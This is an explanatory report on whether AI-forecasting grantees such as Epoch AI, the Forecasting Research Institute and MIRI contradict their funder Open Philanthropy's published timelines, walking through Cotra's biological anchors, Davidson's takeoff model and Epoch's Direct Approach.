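# AI safety grantees whose published forecasts contradict their funder's

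## The funder, its grantees and what counts as a contradiction

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder based in San Francisco, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has paid for much of the work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its researchers have published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and of how quickly AI will go from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several organisations it funds have also published forecasts, and some of these contradict the funder's.

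Whoever is right about AI, the disagreements matter because they may show how much a funder influences its grantees. A research group that depends on one large donor has an obvious motive not to tell that donor its numbers are wrong, even if nobody at the donor asks for tact. When grantees contradict their funder in public and keep receiving grants, this may suggest that the funder's research constrains them very little. The evidence may be weaker than it seems, because a funder can also shape a field by choosing groups that already share its views, and because some apparent contradictions disappear when the forecasts are compared closely.

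### A grantmaker that also forecasts

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly on giving away Good Ventures' money. Coefficient Giving (2025) puts the total at over $4 billion, for causes from malaria to factory farming, and dates its first work on AI safety to 2015.

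The new name reflects a change in who funds the organisation. Donors other than Good Ventures contributed more than $100 million in 2024, but outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy was another name for the Moskovitz foundation. The old name, adopted in 2014, also referred to the organisation's unusual transparency. Staff once published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, but according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), they stopped doing this as the organisation grew.

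Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts came from a project called worldview investigations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and led it for many years, explained the project's origin in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*. The team was committing large amounts of money and talent on the premise that AI might make this the most important century in history, but the argument for the premise existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in circulating documents. "It felt very unhealthy to be making that bet" on this basis, he said. His colleagues started the project to write up the main parts of the argument at length so that sceptics could attack them.

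Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI includes the two reports most relevant here. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimates when someone will be able to afford to train a transformative AI model, and Tom Davidson's 2023 report estimates how long AI will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The list also includes a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky argued that there was a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

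Open Philanthropy therefore both produced forecasts and funded researchers who might dispute them. A grantee who disputes Cotra's or Davidson's work has more at stake than a university economist who disputes a colleague's forecast, because Karnofsky tied that work directly to how his team spent its money.

### Three grantees

Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch AI. Seven researchers started it in 2022, and *Announcing Epoch* gave its mission as clarifying when and how transformative AI will come about. It collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them, builds benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), runs those tests on new models and publishes forecasts. The founders named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and one of their two advisers was Davidson, an Open Philanthropy forecaster. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Epoch in June 2022. It later added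 a smaller grant for what it called Epoch's own "worldview investigations", the name Karnofsky's team used for its forecasting project, so Epoch was partly working on its funder's questions.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Coefficient Giving as by far its largest donor. Epoch says there that it does not lobby or advocate policies, and that it is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, a question on which it says its staff are split. It will point out a policy's consequences, such as how many developers a regulation would cover, but will not recommend for or against the policy.

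The same page says that Epoch considers whether it will have full control over what it publishes before taking on a partner, and that it cares deeply about saying what it believes to be true, whoever paid for the research. This is weaker than a guarantee, because control is one of six questions that Epoch weighs, alongside whether it can learn from the partner and whether the price is right. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a nearly identical list without the question about control, though an older version of the funding page, Epoch AI's *Our funding*, already included it. Sevilla did promise that Epoch would always report what the data show rather than fit them to a narrative. He also acknowledged a lapse with a different funder, OpenAI, which had commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch told contributors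 where the money came from only if they asked. Epoch's publishing record is therefore better evidence of its independence than its stated principles.

People disagree about whether Epoch is an AI safety organisation. Open Philanthropy filed its first grant to Epoch under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*). Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, called Epoch a governance institution, while Sevilla insists that it is not a policy think tank. The argument intensified in April 2025, when co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees left to create Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. Some people in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is high, complained that a safety group's former staff were now speeding AI up. Others replied that Epoch had only studied where AI was heading and had never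 taken a side on safety. But another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the safety organisation Apollo Research.

Whether Epoch counts as an AI safety group matters somewhat here. If it never shared the funder's outlook on risk, its dissent is easier to explain and is weaker evidence of how freely a committed safety group would speak.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. FRI had launched by December 2022. In *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)*, it said it aimed to make forecasts more useful to decision-makers and to fill gaps in the science, such as how to handle very unlikely events and how to reward good answers to questions that nobody can check for decades.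 Much of its output consists of other people's judgements. FRI's *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters who make predictions about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. The funder also treats FRI as a forecasting organisation rather than an AI one, and filed its 2025 support under "Forecasting" in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025).

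Of the three, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says its purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe. It is also by far the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first goal was to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years, Yudkowsky concluded that making such a system share human values was an unsolved problem, and the institute began working on it. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the following years on the mathematical foundations of the problem. MIRI now considers that effort a failure. It expects human extinction as the default outcome if companies build smarter-than-human AI on the present course, and it calls for AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem.

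Open Philanthropy knew about MIRI's pessimism when it first gave it money, in 2016. It had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research and gave a third of the $1.5 million a year that it had considered. It made the grant partly because MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents, and because it thought a field benefits from having some people who look for ways the standard approaches could go wrong. Open Philanthropy was therefore deliberately funding disagreement. Its funding for MIRI had passed $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

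The same document also shows how a forecast can affect a grant decision. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers agreed strongly that MIRI's mathematical research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Someone who expected AI in 15 years and someone who expected it in 60 would therefore have valued MIRI's main programme differently, even if they agreed about the quality of its papers. In this way, a funder's timeline, its forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, can affect a grantee without anyone trying to change the grantee's mind.

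### Five tests for a contradiction

A publication clearly contradicts the funder's forecasts if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The funder had already published a figure.
2. The grantee held the funder's money, or was seeking it, when it published.
3. Both forecast the same quantity.
4. The gap between them is larger than the uncertainty the funder itself stated.
5. The grantee holds the view as an organisation, and not merely one of its authors or a panel that it surveyed.

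The funder's disclaimers complicate the requirement of a published figure. Its 2024 list of AI writings came with a warning that they do not represent an institutional view. The warning said "No such view exists" because the funder's staff and grantees often disagree. A reply from the funder's side in the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also advised readers not to think of Open Philanthropy as having a single view on such questions. Taken literally, these statements would make contradiction impossible, since the funder would have no view to contradict.

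Karnofsky described the reports as a write-up of what his team believed and was acting on. Jason Schukraft (2023), announcing the winners of the contest Open Philanthropy ran to find challenges to its thinking, referred to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". This report therefore treats a figure as the funder's if the funder's researchers published it as part of their work there, even if some of the staff dissent from it. Each such figure is still the forecast of named people, which colleagues were free to doubt.

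The condition about money excludes groups with no funding at stake, because their forecasts can't show whether grantees feel free to contradict the funder. Epoch's founders published their first well-known paper, on the growth of computing power in AI training, before they set up the organisation, so it is not evidence of what Epoch is willing to publish as a grantee. Applicants count along with grantees because they have at least as much reason to avoid contradicting the funder.

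Forecasts are hard to compare because they define their terms differently. Epoch's founders defined transformative AI by its effect on society, as Karnofsky had. The 2024 list describes it as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation, and introduces the timeline reports as being about systems that can do almost any intellectual task at human level. Systems meeting these definitions could arrive years apart. An AI might match people at every desk job well before the economy changed as much as it did in the nineteenth century, so two researchers could give different dates without disagreeing. Arrival dates and takeoff speeds are also separate questions. A grantee who thinks AI will take a decade to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks has contradicted Davidson if Davidson's estimate is much shorter, but has not yet disagreed with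 Cotra.

The funder's own uncertainty also affects what counts as a contradiction. Karnofsky's 2016 claim was a probability of more than 10% by 2036. A grantee whose best single guess was 2060 might still put 12% on the years before 2036, and would then agree with him. The vaguer a forecast is, the harder it is to contradict, and a critic could reject every step of a model and still reach a date within its range. Disputes about a model's inputs therefore deserve attention even where the two final dates overlap, though they are weaker evidence of a contradiction than conflicting conclusions.

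The last condition matters most for Epoch, which encourages its staff to offer personal opinions and employs people who disagree with one another. An essay by one Epoch researcher may be blunt about the funder's forecasts without representing anyone else's view. This is somewhat unfair, because a report by Cotra or Davidson counts as the funder's forecast while an essay by an Epoch researcher does not count as Epoch's. I treat them differently because the funder's reports fed into decisions about grants, whereas a grantee that lets staff dissent under their own names can always say that an opinion was the employee's alone. Readers who find the condition too strict can drop it and will find more contradictions, but each will be slightly weaker evidence that the grantee disagrees with its funder.

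FRI's first large project shows how a case can pass some of these tests and fail others. In 2022 its team completed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 subject experts and skilled forecasters debated and estimated threats to humanity over the next century. The funder's figures were already in print. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records support for Tetlock's planning from October 2021, and FRI had its own grants by the time it published the results. Open Philanthropy also gave FRI a separate prize for the write-up, because it was interested in challenges to its worldview. Whether the two sides forecast the same thing, and by how much they differ, has to be checked for each question, since an estimate of the chance of extinction cannot contradict a forecast of a date.

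The case fails the remaining condition outright because the forecasts came from the tournament's participants rather than from FRI. FRI would have done its job equally well had they all agreed with Cotra. The tournament shows that a grantee was willing to publish results its funder might not like, which has some value, but it does not show that FRI itself reached a conclusion that contradicted the funder's.

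## How Open Philanthropy's timeline and takeoff forecasts were built

Ajeya Cotra worked on her timeline report from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted a draft that September, after an internal review. Open Philanthropy described the report as informal, though it ran to 169 pages (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

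It is hard to forecast an invention directly, so Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative system would need and when someone could afford that much. Training compute is the number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. This approach only works if compute is the main obstacle. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020, with a large but not astronomical amount of compute, would be enough to produce a transformative system.

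### How much compute transformative AI would need

Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors, and the most important ones start from the human brain. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a transformative model would have to be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks were less efficient than biological ones. She took the brain's size from a separate Open Philanthropy study by Joe Carlsmith, which estimated how many calculations per second would match the brain. A common middle estimate is 10¹⁵ per second.

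A model's size determines how much compute it uses for each second of "thinking". Training compute also depends on how many attempts the model needs at a task and how long each attempt lasts. A million attempts at an hour-long task take 3,600 times as much compute as a million attempts at a one-second task. Cotra called the length of an attempt the effective horizon length, and the technical reviewers of her report found this part the most contentious.

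People can often break long tasks into short ones. A model that has learned to read a half-finished essay and write a good next sentence could produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. If scientific research can be broken down in the same way, training a transformative model might be fairly cheap. If it can't, each attempt at a task during training might have to last for months.

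Cotra dealt with this by using several versions of the brain comparison. Her short-horizon anchor assumed attempts of between one and 1,000 seconds of thinking, and her long-horizon anchor assumed attempts that could last for years, with a medium-horizon anchor in between. Of her three other anchors, the lifetime anchor used the computation a person's brain performs as the person grows up, and the evolution anchor used the computation all animals' brains performed over evolutionary history. The genome anchor based the number of adjustable values in the model on the size of the human genome.

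She then weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. The weights add up to 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. This gave her a probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020's methods. Astral Codex Ten, in a 2023 review of Tom Davidson's work, puts the median at 10³⁵ FLOP, about a trillion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020.

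### When someone could afford it

Three trends in Cotra's model close this gap. Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the values that she used:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and this doubles every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until spending reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it grows with that economy at about 3% a year.
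- **FLOP per dollar.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and this doubles roughly every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when this condition holds:

*compute needed with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020 ≤ spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar*

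Take the median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every three years and that spending grows by only 3% a year after 2040.

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP that it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.9 × 10³³ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 9.8 × 10³² |
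| 2050 | $243 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10³² | 9.8 × 10³¹ |

The largest training run projected for 2030 falls short of the required 10³⁵ FLOP by a factor of about a million. The shortfall narrows to a factor of about 200 in 2040 and disappears in 2050. If the requirement were 10³² FLOP, the same trends would meet it in 2038. Because the trends are exponential, lowering the requirement a thousandfold moves the date by only 12 years, and a small change in a trend's growth rate can have a large effect over 30 years.

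In her full calculation, Cotra did this for every possible requirement and weighted each date by the probability of the requirement that produced it. This gave her a probability for each year.

The calculation estimates when a company could pay for the training run. The company would still have to hire researchers, run experiments and work out how to give the model enough attempts at the right tasks, so the system might arrive later. It could also arrive earlier if someone found a much cheaper method or if weaker AI systems sped up research. Karnofsky thought an earlier arrival was more likely than a later one, but he preferred to be cautious and ended up with dates close to Cotra's.

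### Cotra's dates, and why she moved them

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives about an 8% probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median. She later said that the model's results had roughly matched her overall view at the time, because other ways of thinking about the question did little to change it.

Cotra also published results for more conservative and more aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative case, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive case. The conservative median was 2090, so a grantee who expected transformative AI in 2080 would have disagreed with her best guess but stayed within the range she had published.

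In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 35% chance by 2036, up from about 15%, and a 60% chance by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a system that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. If human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field move ten times faster would cut that to one year.

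This change also made her more optimistic that a transformative model could be trained cheaply. She had thought that such a model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it to do so would take long, expensive attempts. Coding systems that sped up AI research might not need that ability, so she gave more weight to the possibility that developers could build a transformative model by scaling up language models to about the size of the brain.

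Cotra also corrected her 2020 starting figure for FLOP per dollar, which had been nearly ten times too low. She had based it on an older chip and on rental prices higher than those big companies pay, and she had underestimated how much of a chip's capacity developers use. In the worked example above, this correction alone moves the date from 2050 to about 2046.

Her other reasons were less specific. Deep learning had not stalled in the two years since she finished the report, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. Her model had also treated hardware and software progress as fixed trends, though both would speed up as AI attracted more money and began to help with research. She found the developments that pointed the other way much weaker.

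Cotra acknowledged that she might be changing her mind too slowly, because a big revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. But most of the people around her already believed in short timelines. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, though she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too early. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the social pressure on the funder's own forecaster was towards earlier dates. A grantee who argued for later dates would probably have faced the same pressure.

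Cotra has since shortened her timelines further. In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, her figures implied a 25% chance of reaching a milestone considerably weaker than transformative AI by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Because the milestone is weaker, these dates are not directly comparable with her earlier ones. Her 2020 model gave only about 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2031 or 2032.

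### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speed addressed one of the simplifications that Cotra regretted, the fixed trends. Davidson, who has since joined the research organisation Forethought, kept her basic framework, in which AI becomes more capable as its "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress) grows. He made two large changes. In his model, research spending drives progress in chips and software, and AI systems do a growing share of that research before they can do everything. Epoch built the software for the model.

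Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Cognitive tasks include everything that someone could do remotely or that relies on the brain, so they cover a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the work of fixing the pipe. The report weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020, so AI reaches the 20% mark when it could readily perform tasks that account for a fifth of those earnings.

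"Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it, whether or not they do. Davidson was forecasting what AI can do, and he expected its use to spread more slowly. He thought that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, they would take about ten years to go from performing 20% of tasks in practice to more than 95%. Someone who predicts a decade of gradual economic change may therefore agree with him.

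The length of takeoff depends on how much harder full automation is than partial automation and on how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He considered anything from 10 to a billion times possible, according to Astral Codex Ten. His median requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020's algorithms, so AI would reach the 20% mark at about 10³² FLOP.

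Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take nearly six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate. His central estimate of about three years implies growth of a little over twentyfold a year.

Part of this speed comes from increased spending. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth around $10 trillion a year, while the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. His model includes a "wakeup" around 2034, when investors notice this and spending begins to climb at rates like those of wartime industry. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already described that date as far too late.

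The rest comes from AI doing the research. Davidson borrowed a type of model from growth economics in which each improvement takes more research than the last, so progress continues only if research effort keeps growing. AI can supply that effort because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. In one of his examples, a company trains a human-level system with 10³² FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same chips to run copies of it. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the company can run 100 million.

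He then estimated what these copies could achieve. About 20,000 good researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling took 40,000 years of one person's work. He assumed that a doubling would be 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrived and would take 4 million years of work. Divided among 100 million AI researchers, that is about two weeks. Davidson rounded it up to a month.

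He did not assume that the whole economy or all of research would speed up this much, because some steps have to wait for experiments, factories or people. The model has a parameter for how much such steps hold everything else back, and he used evidence from economics to set it at a level where bottlenecks matter a lot. At that level, even an unlimited supply of thinking would make the economy only about four times larger if machinery and technology stayed fixed.

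The full model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones. Davidson ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value from a range he had chosen, and adjusted the results by hand for things the model left out, such as sudden jumps in AI ability. Even without such jumps, he put about a 15% chance on takeoff lasting less than a year and about 60% on less than five years. He expected superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every cognitive task, less than a year after takeoff ended. He warned that further arguments could easily change his probabilities a lot.

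The three-year figure is therefore the centre of a wide range, and a grantee would need to predict a takeoff of well over five years to be clearly outside it. Davidson did find it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model. He had to assume that full automation would take at least 10³⁸ FLOP, which is a hundred times his median and about as much as Cotra's long-horizon anchor.

The model also links takeoff speed to timelines, so two forecasts can look more opposed than they are. A slower takeoff, if full automation is equally hard either way, means that useful but limited AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. Davidson found that a takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. A grantee who expects a slower takeoff than he did might therefore expect human-level AI sooner.

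Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The review noted that this was odd, because his model adds a force that speeds AI up and so should give an earlier date than Cotra's. His date was earlier than her original median of 2052, but by then she had moved to 2040, partly because his work had persuaded her. Davidson had also built on Cotra's framework, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence.

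Scott Alexander also suspected, in Astral Codex Ten, that people who build such models adjust the inputs until the answer matches prevailing opinion. He exempted Davidson's three-year takeoff forecast because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

### A forecast that ignores the technology

Two years before the takeoff report, Davidson published a forecast for Open Philanthropy that deliberately used almost no information about how AI works. He asked how likely human-level AI would seem to someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build it and how often comparable research efforts succeed. He called the results semi-informative priors because they are starting estimates to revise using other evidence.

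The idea extends a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failed attempts, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next one. Counting each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as an attempt gives 64 failures by 2020 and a 1 in 66 chance of success the following year. But the rule implies that AI had a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal.

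Davidson replaced that 50% with a much lower figure based on other research goals. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, it falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years without success, which gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036 and 18% by 2100. He also counted attempts by the amount of research or compute that went into the field. Both have grown quickly, so this method counts many more attempts in the years just ahead and raises the near-term probability.

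Tom Davidson estimated that someone with no view on deep learning should put the chance of human-level AI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Cotra's estimate for 2100 was 78%, and the difference comes from her confidence that enough compute would make existing methods work.

### The spread among the funder's own forecasts

| Forecast | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
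| Cotra's model (2020), best guess | 18% | 46% by 2050 | 78% | 2050 (her own) |
| Cotra's model, conservative case | 2% | | 60% | 2090 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors (2021) | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% | after 2100 |
| Cotra's revised view (2022) | 35% | 60% by 2050 | | 2040 |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | | | | 2043 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Cotra's model estimates the year when training becomes affordable, her 2022 figures are personal judgements based on a less demanding definition, and Davidson was forecasting AI that can do every cognitive task. Still, differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole gap between a 20% chance by 2100 and a 60% chance by 2050. Davidson wrote both the most sceptical forecast in the table and one of the least sceptical, because he was asking what different kinds of evidence implied. By 2023 he said that his own probability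 of human-level AI by 2060 had gone up.

Open Philanthropy published these forecasts without combining them, which fits its later statement that it had no institutional view. Karnofsky did not treat even Cotra's forecast as a prediction of a particular year. He valued her method for the limits it put on plausible dates, as the title of his *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates, and he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of it.

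A grantee's forecast can therefore contradict one of these figures and agree with another. A 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would match Cotra's 2020 estimate but be less than half her 2022 estimate and nearly twice the estimate from Davidson's priors.

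## Disputes over how much computation transformative AI needs

Researchers at two Open Philanthropy grantees disputed Cotra's 2020 estimate of the training compute that transformative AI needs. Epoch AI published a method that bases the estimate on language models instead of brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that no one can work out from biology how much compute an AI will need. Both pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's report did.

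### Epoch's alternative to brain comparisons

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* that Cotra's model has so many adjustable inputs that its estimates of compute span more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also objected that it forecasts only human-level AI and no earlier milestones, so nobody can check it against events along the way.

Barnett and Besiroglu's alternative, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, relies on the idea that a machine whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's must be at least as competent as the expert. Alan Turing's imitation game uses the same idea. They define a model's *k-performance* as the average amount of its output that a judge needs to see before reliably telling it from a human expert. One of their examples is a chess program that a grandmaster could identify only after 250 moves. Nearly all games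 end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

To estimate k-performance for models that nobody has built, they used a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's error to its size and its training data. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their error, called the loss, is high when they gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this scaling law in 2022:

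*L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Barnett and Besiroglu treat *E* as the unpredictability of human writing, so the reducible loss, *L − E*, measures how far the model is from writing as people do. If developers split their compute between model size and data in the best proportion, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

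The next step is to work out how much text a judge needs. Imagine a judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. She starts with even odds, updates them after every token and stops when she is confident either way. The smaller the reducible loss, the less each token tells her. Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains that halving it doubles the time she needs. Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply her figure by a slowdown factor, *s*:

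*k ≈ s × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) ÷ (L − E)*

Here γ is the judge's required confidence. At 90% confidence, the terms containing γ come to about 1.76.

When the paper came out, the largest training runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP. With Epoch's central values, a model of that scale has a reducible loss of about 0.14, and the perfect judge would identify its text as machine-written after 13 tokens. Epoch's median slowdown factor is 53, so a human expert would need nearly 700 tokens, or about a page. An average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. To go undetected by an expert for that long, a model would need one-eighth the reducible loss, which takes nearly a million times as much compute, or about 10³¹ FLOP.

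Epoch's staff polled one another on how long a text a model must be able to produce to count as transformative. The middle of their range was about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers, which raises the computation required to roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median was also 10³⁵ FLOP, although Epoch had rejected her method and her estimate assumed the algorithms of 2020 rather than 2023, as Epoch's did.

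Epoch's range is also nearly as wide as hers. Each doubling of the text's length takes about 90 times as much compute, so a tenfold error in either the length or the slowdown factor changes the compute estimate by a factor of more than three million. Epoch's uncertainty about these two inputs alone gives an 80% range about 18 orders of magnitude wide. Barnett and Besiroglu would reply that experiments can narrow the range. They proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with the perfect judge would measure the slowdown factor. Epoch had no such data when it released its forecast, so it used another staff poll to estimate the factor, which it called perhaps the most subjective input.

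### Why the result is an upper bound

A machine can be very good at a task without doing it as people do, just as a program could beat every human at Go with moves that are obviously a machine's. Writing papers that nobody can tell from a scientist's would be enough to automate much of science, but there may be a way to do it with less compute. Epoch therefore treats its figure as a soft upper bound on the compute required. It thought the true requirement was probably within a few orders of magnitude of the bound if models like those of 2023 remained the main approach. A later version of its forecast adjusts for this by moving every estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP becomes about 10³².

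In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) called the paper's approach elegant and wondered why the reports that Open Philanthropy commissioned had not tried something similar. He noted that a formula with four adjustable constants can fit almost anything, though he worried more about whether the scaling law would continue to hold. He also doubted that evidence builds up as smoothly as the method assumes, since a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that no person would make, like the mangled hands in some AI-generated pictures.

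A more serious doubt for a forecast of transformative AI concerns the assumption that language is ergodic, which means roughly that a long enough sample of it has the same statistics as the whole. Sempere wondered whether this holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries. A model could match the papers scientists have already written without being able to discover anything, and discoveries usually depend on experiments as well as writing. Epoch acknowledged a related problem, that Hoffmann's team measured their law on internet text and not on scientific papers. If imitating scientists is much harder than imitating the internet, 10³⁵ FLOP may be too low to be an upper bound. Sempere still recommended publishing the paper as a forecast that holds only if its assumptions do.

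### Epoch's dates and Cotra's

In May 2023 Epoch released an interactive model that used its own projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress to turn this requirement into dates, much as Cotra had done. The default inputs gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Cotra's personal forecast from the year before had a median of 2040 and a 60% chance by 2050. Epoch's median was only four years earlier than that, but 14 years earlier than her original 2020 median.

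Epoch AI's interactive model gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, four years earlier than Cotra's 2040. Epoch AI described the model's outputs as what a well-informed extrapolation of current trends might predict, and warned that they "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views". At least one of its researchers expected transformative AI later than the model did. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives its author's own probability of transformative AI before 2043 as 47%, which implies a median slightly later than Cotra's.

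Epoch also revised several of the model's inputs in the months after the release, and by January 2024 the median had moved from 2036 to 2029 and the probability of transformative AI by 2050 had risen to 85%. The basic method stayed the same, so the method alone gives little evidence for any particular year.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

Yudkowsky's objection was much broader than Epoch's. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that nobody should use the brain to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, including one with the roboticist Hans Moravec and one with a character called OpenPhil who defends Cotra's report.

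In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that the best supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power someone with that knowledge would need. The first is easy to graph, but Moravec had no way to estimate the other two. In his view, the brain shows only how much computation evolution's design uses, and engineers will use a different design.

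Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use power. He thought brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that the computation forecast seems reasonable only because people know less about how either uses it.

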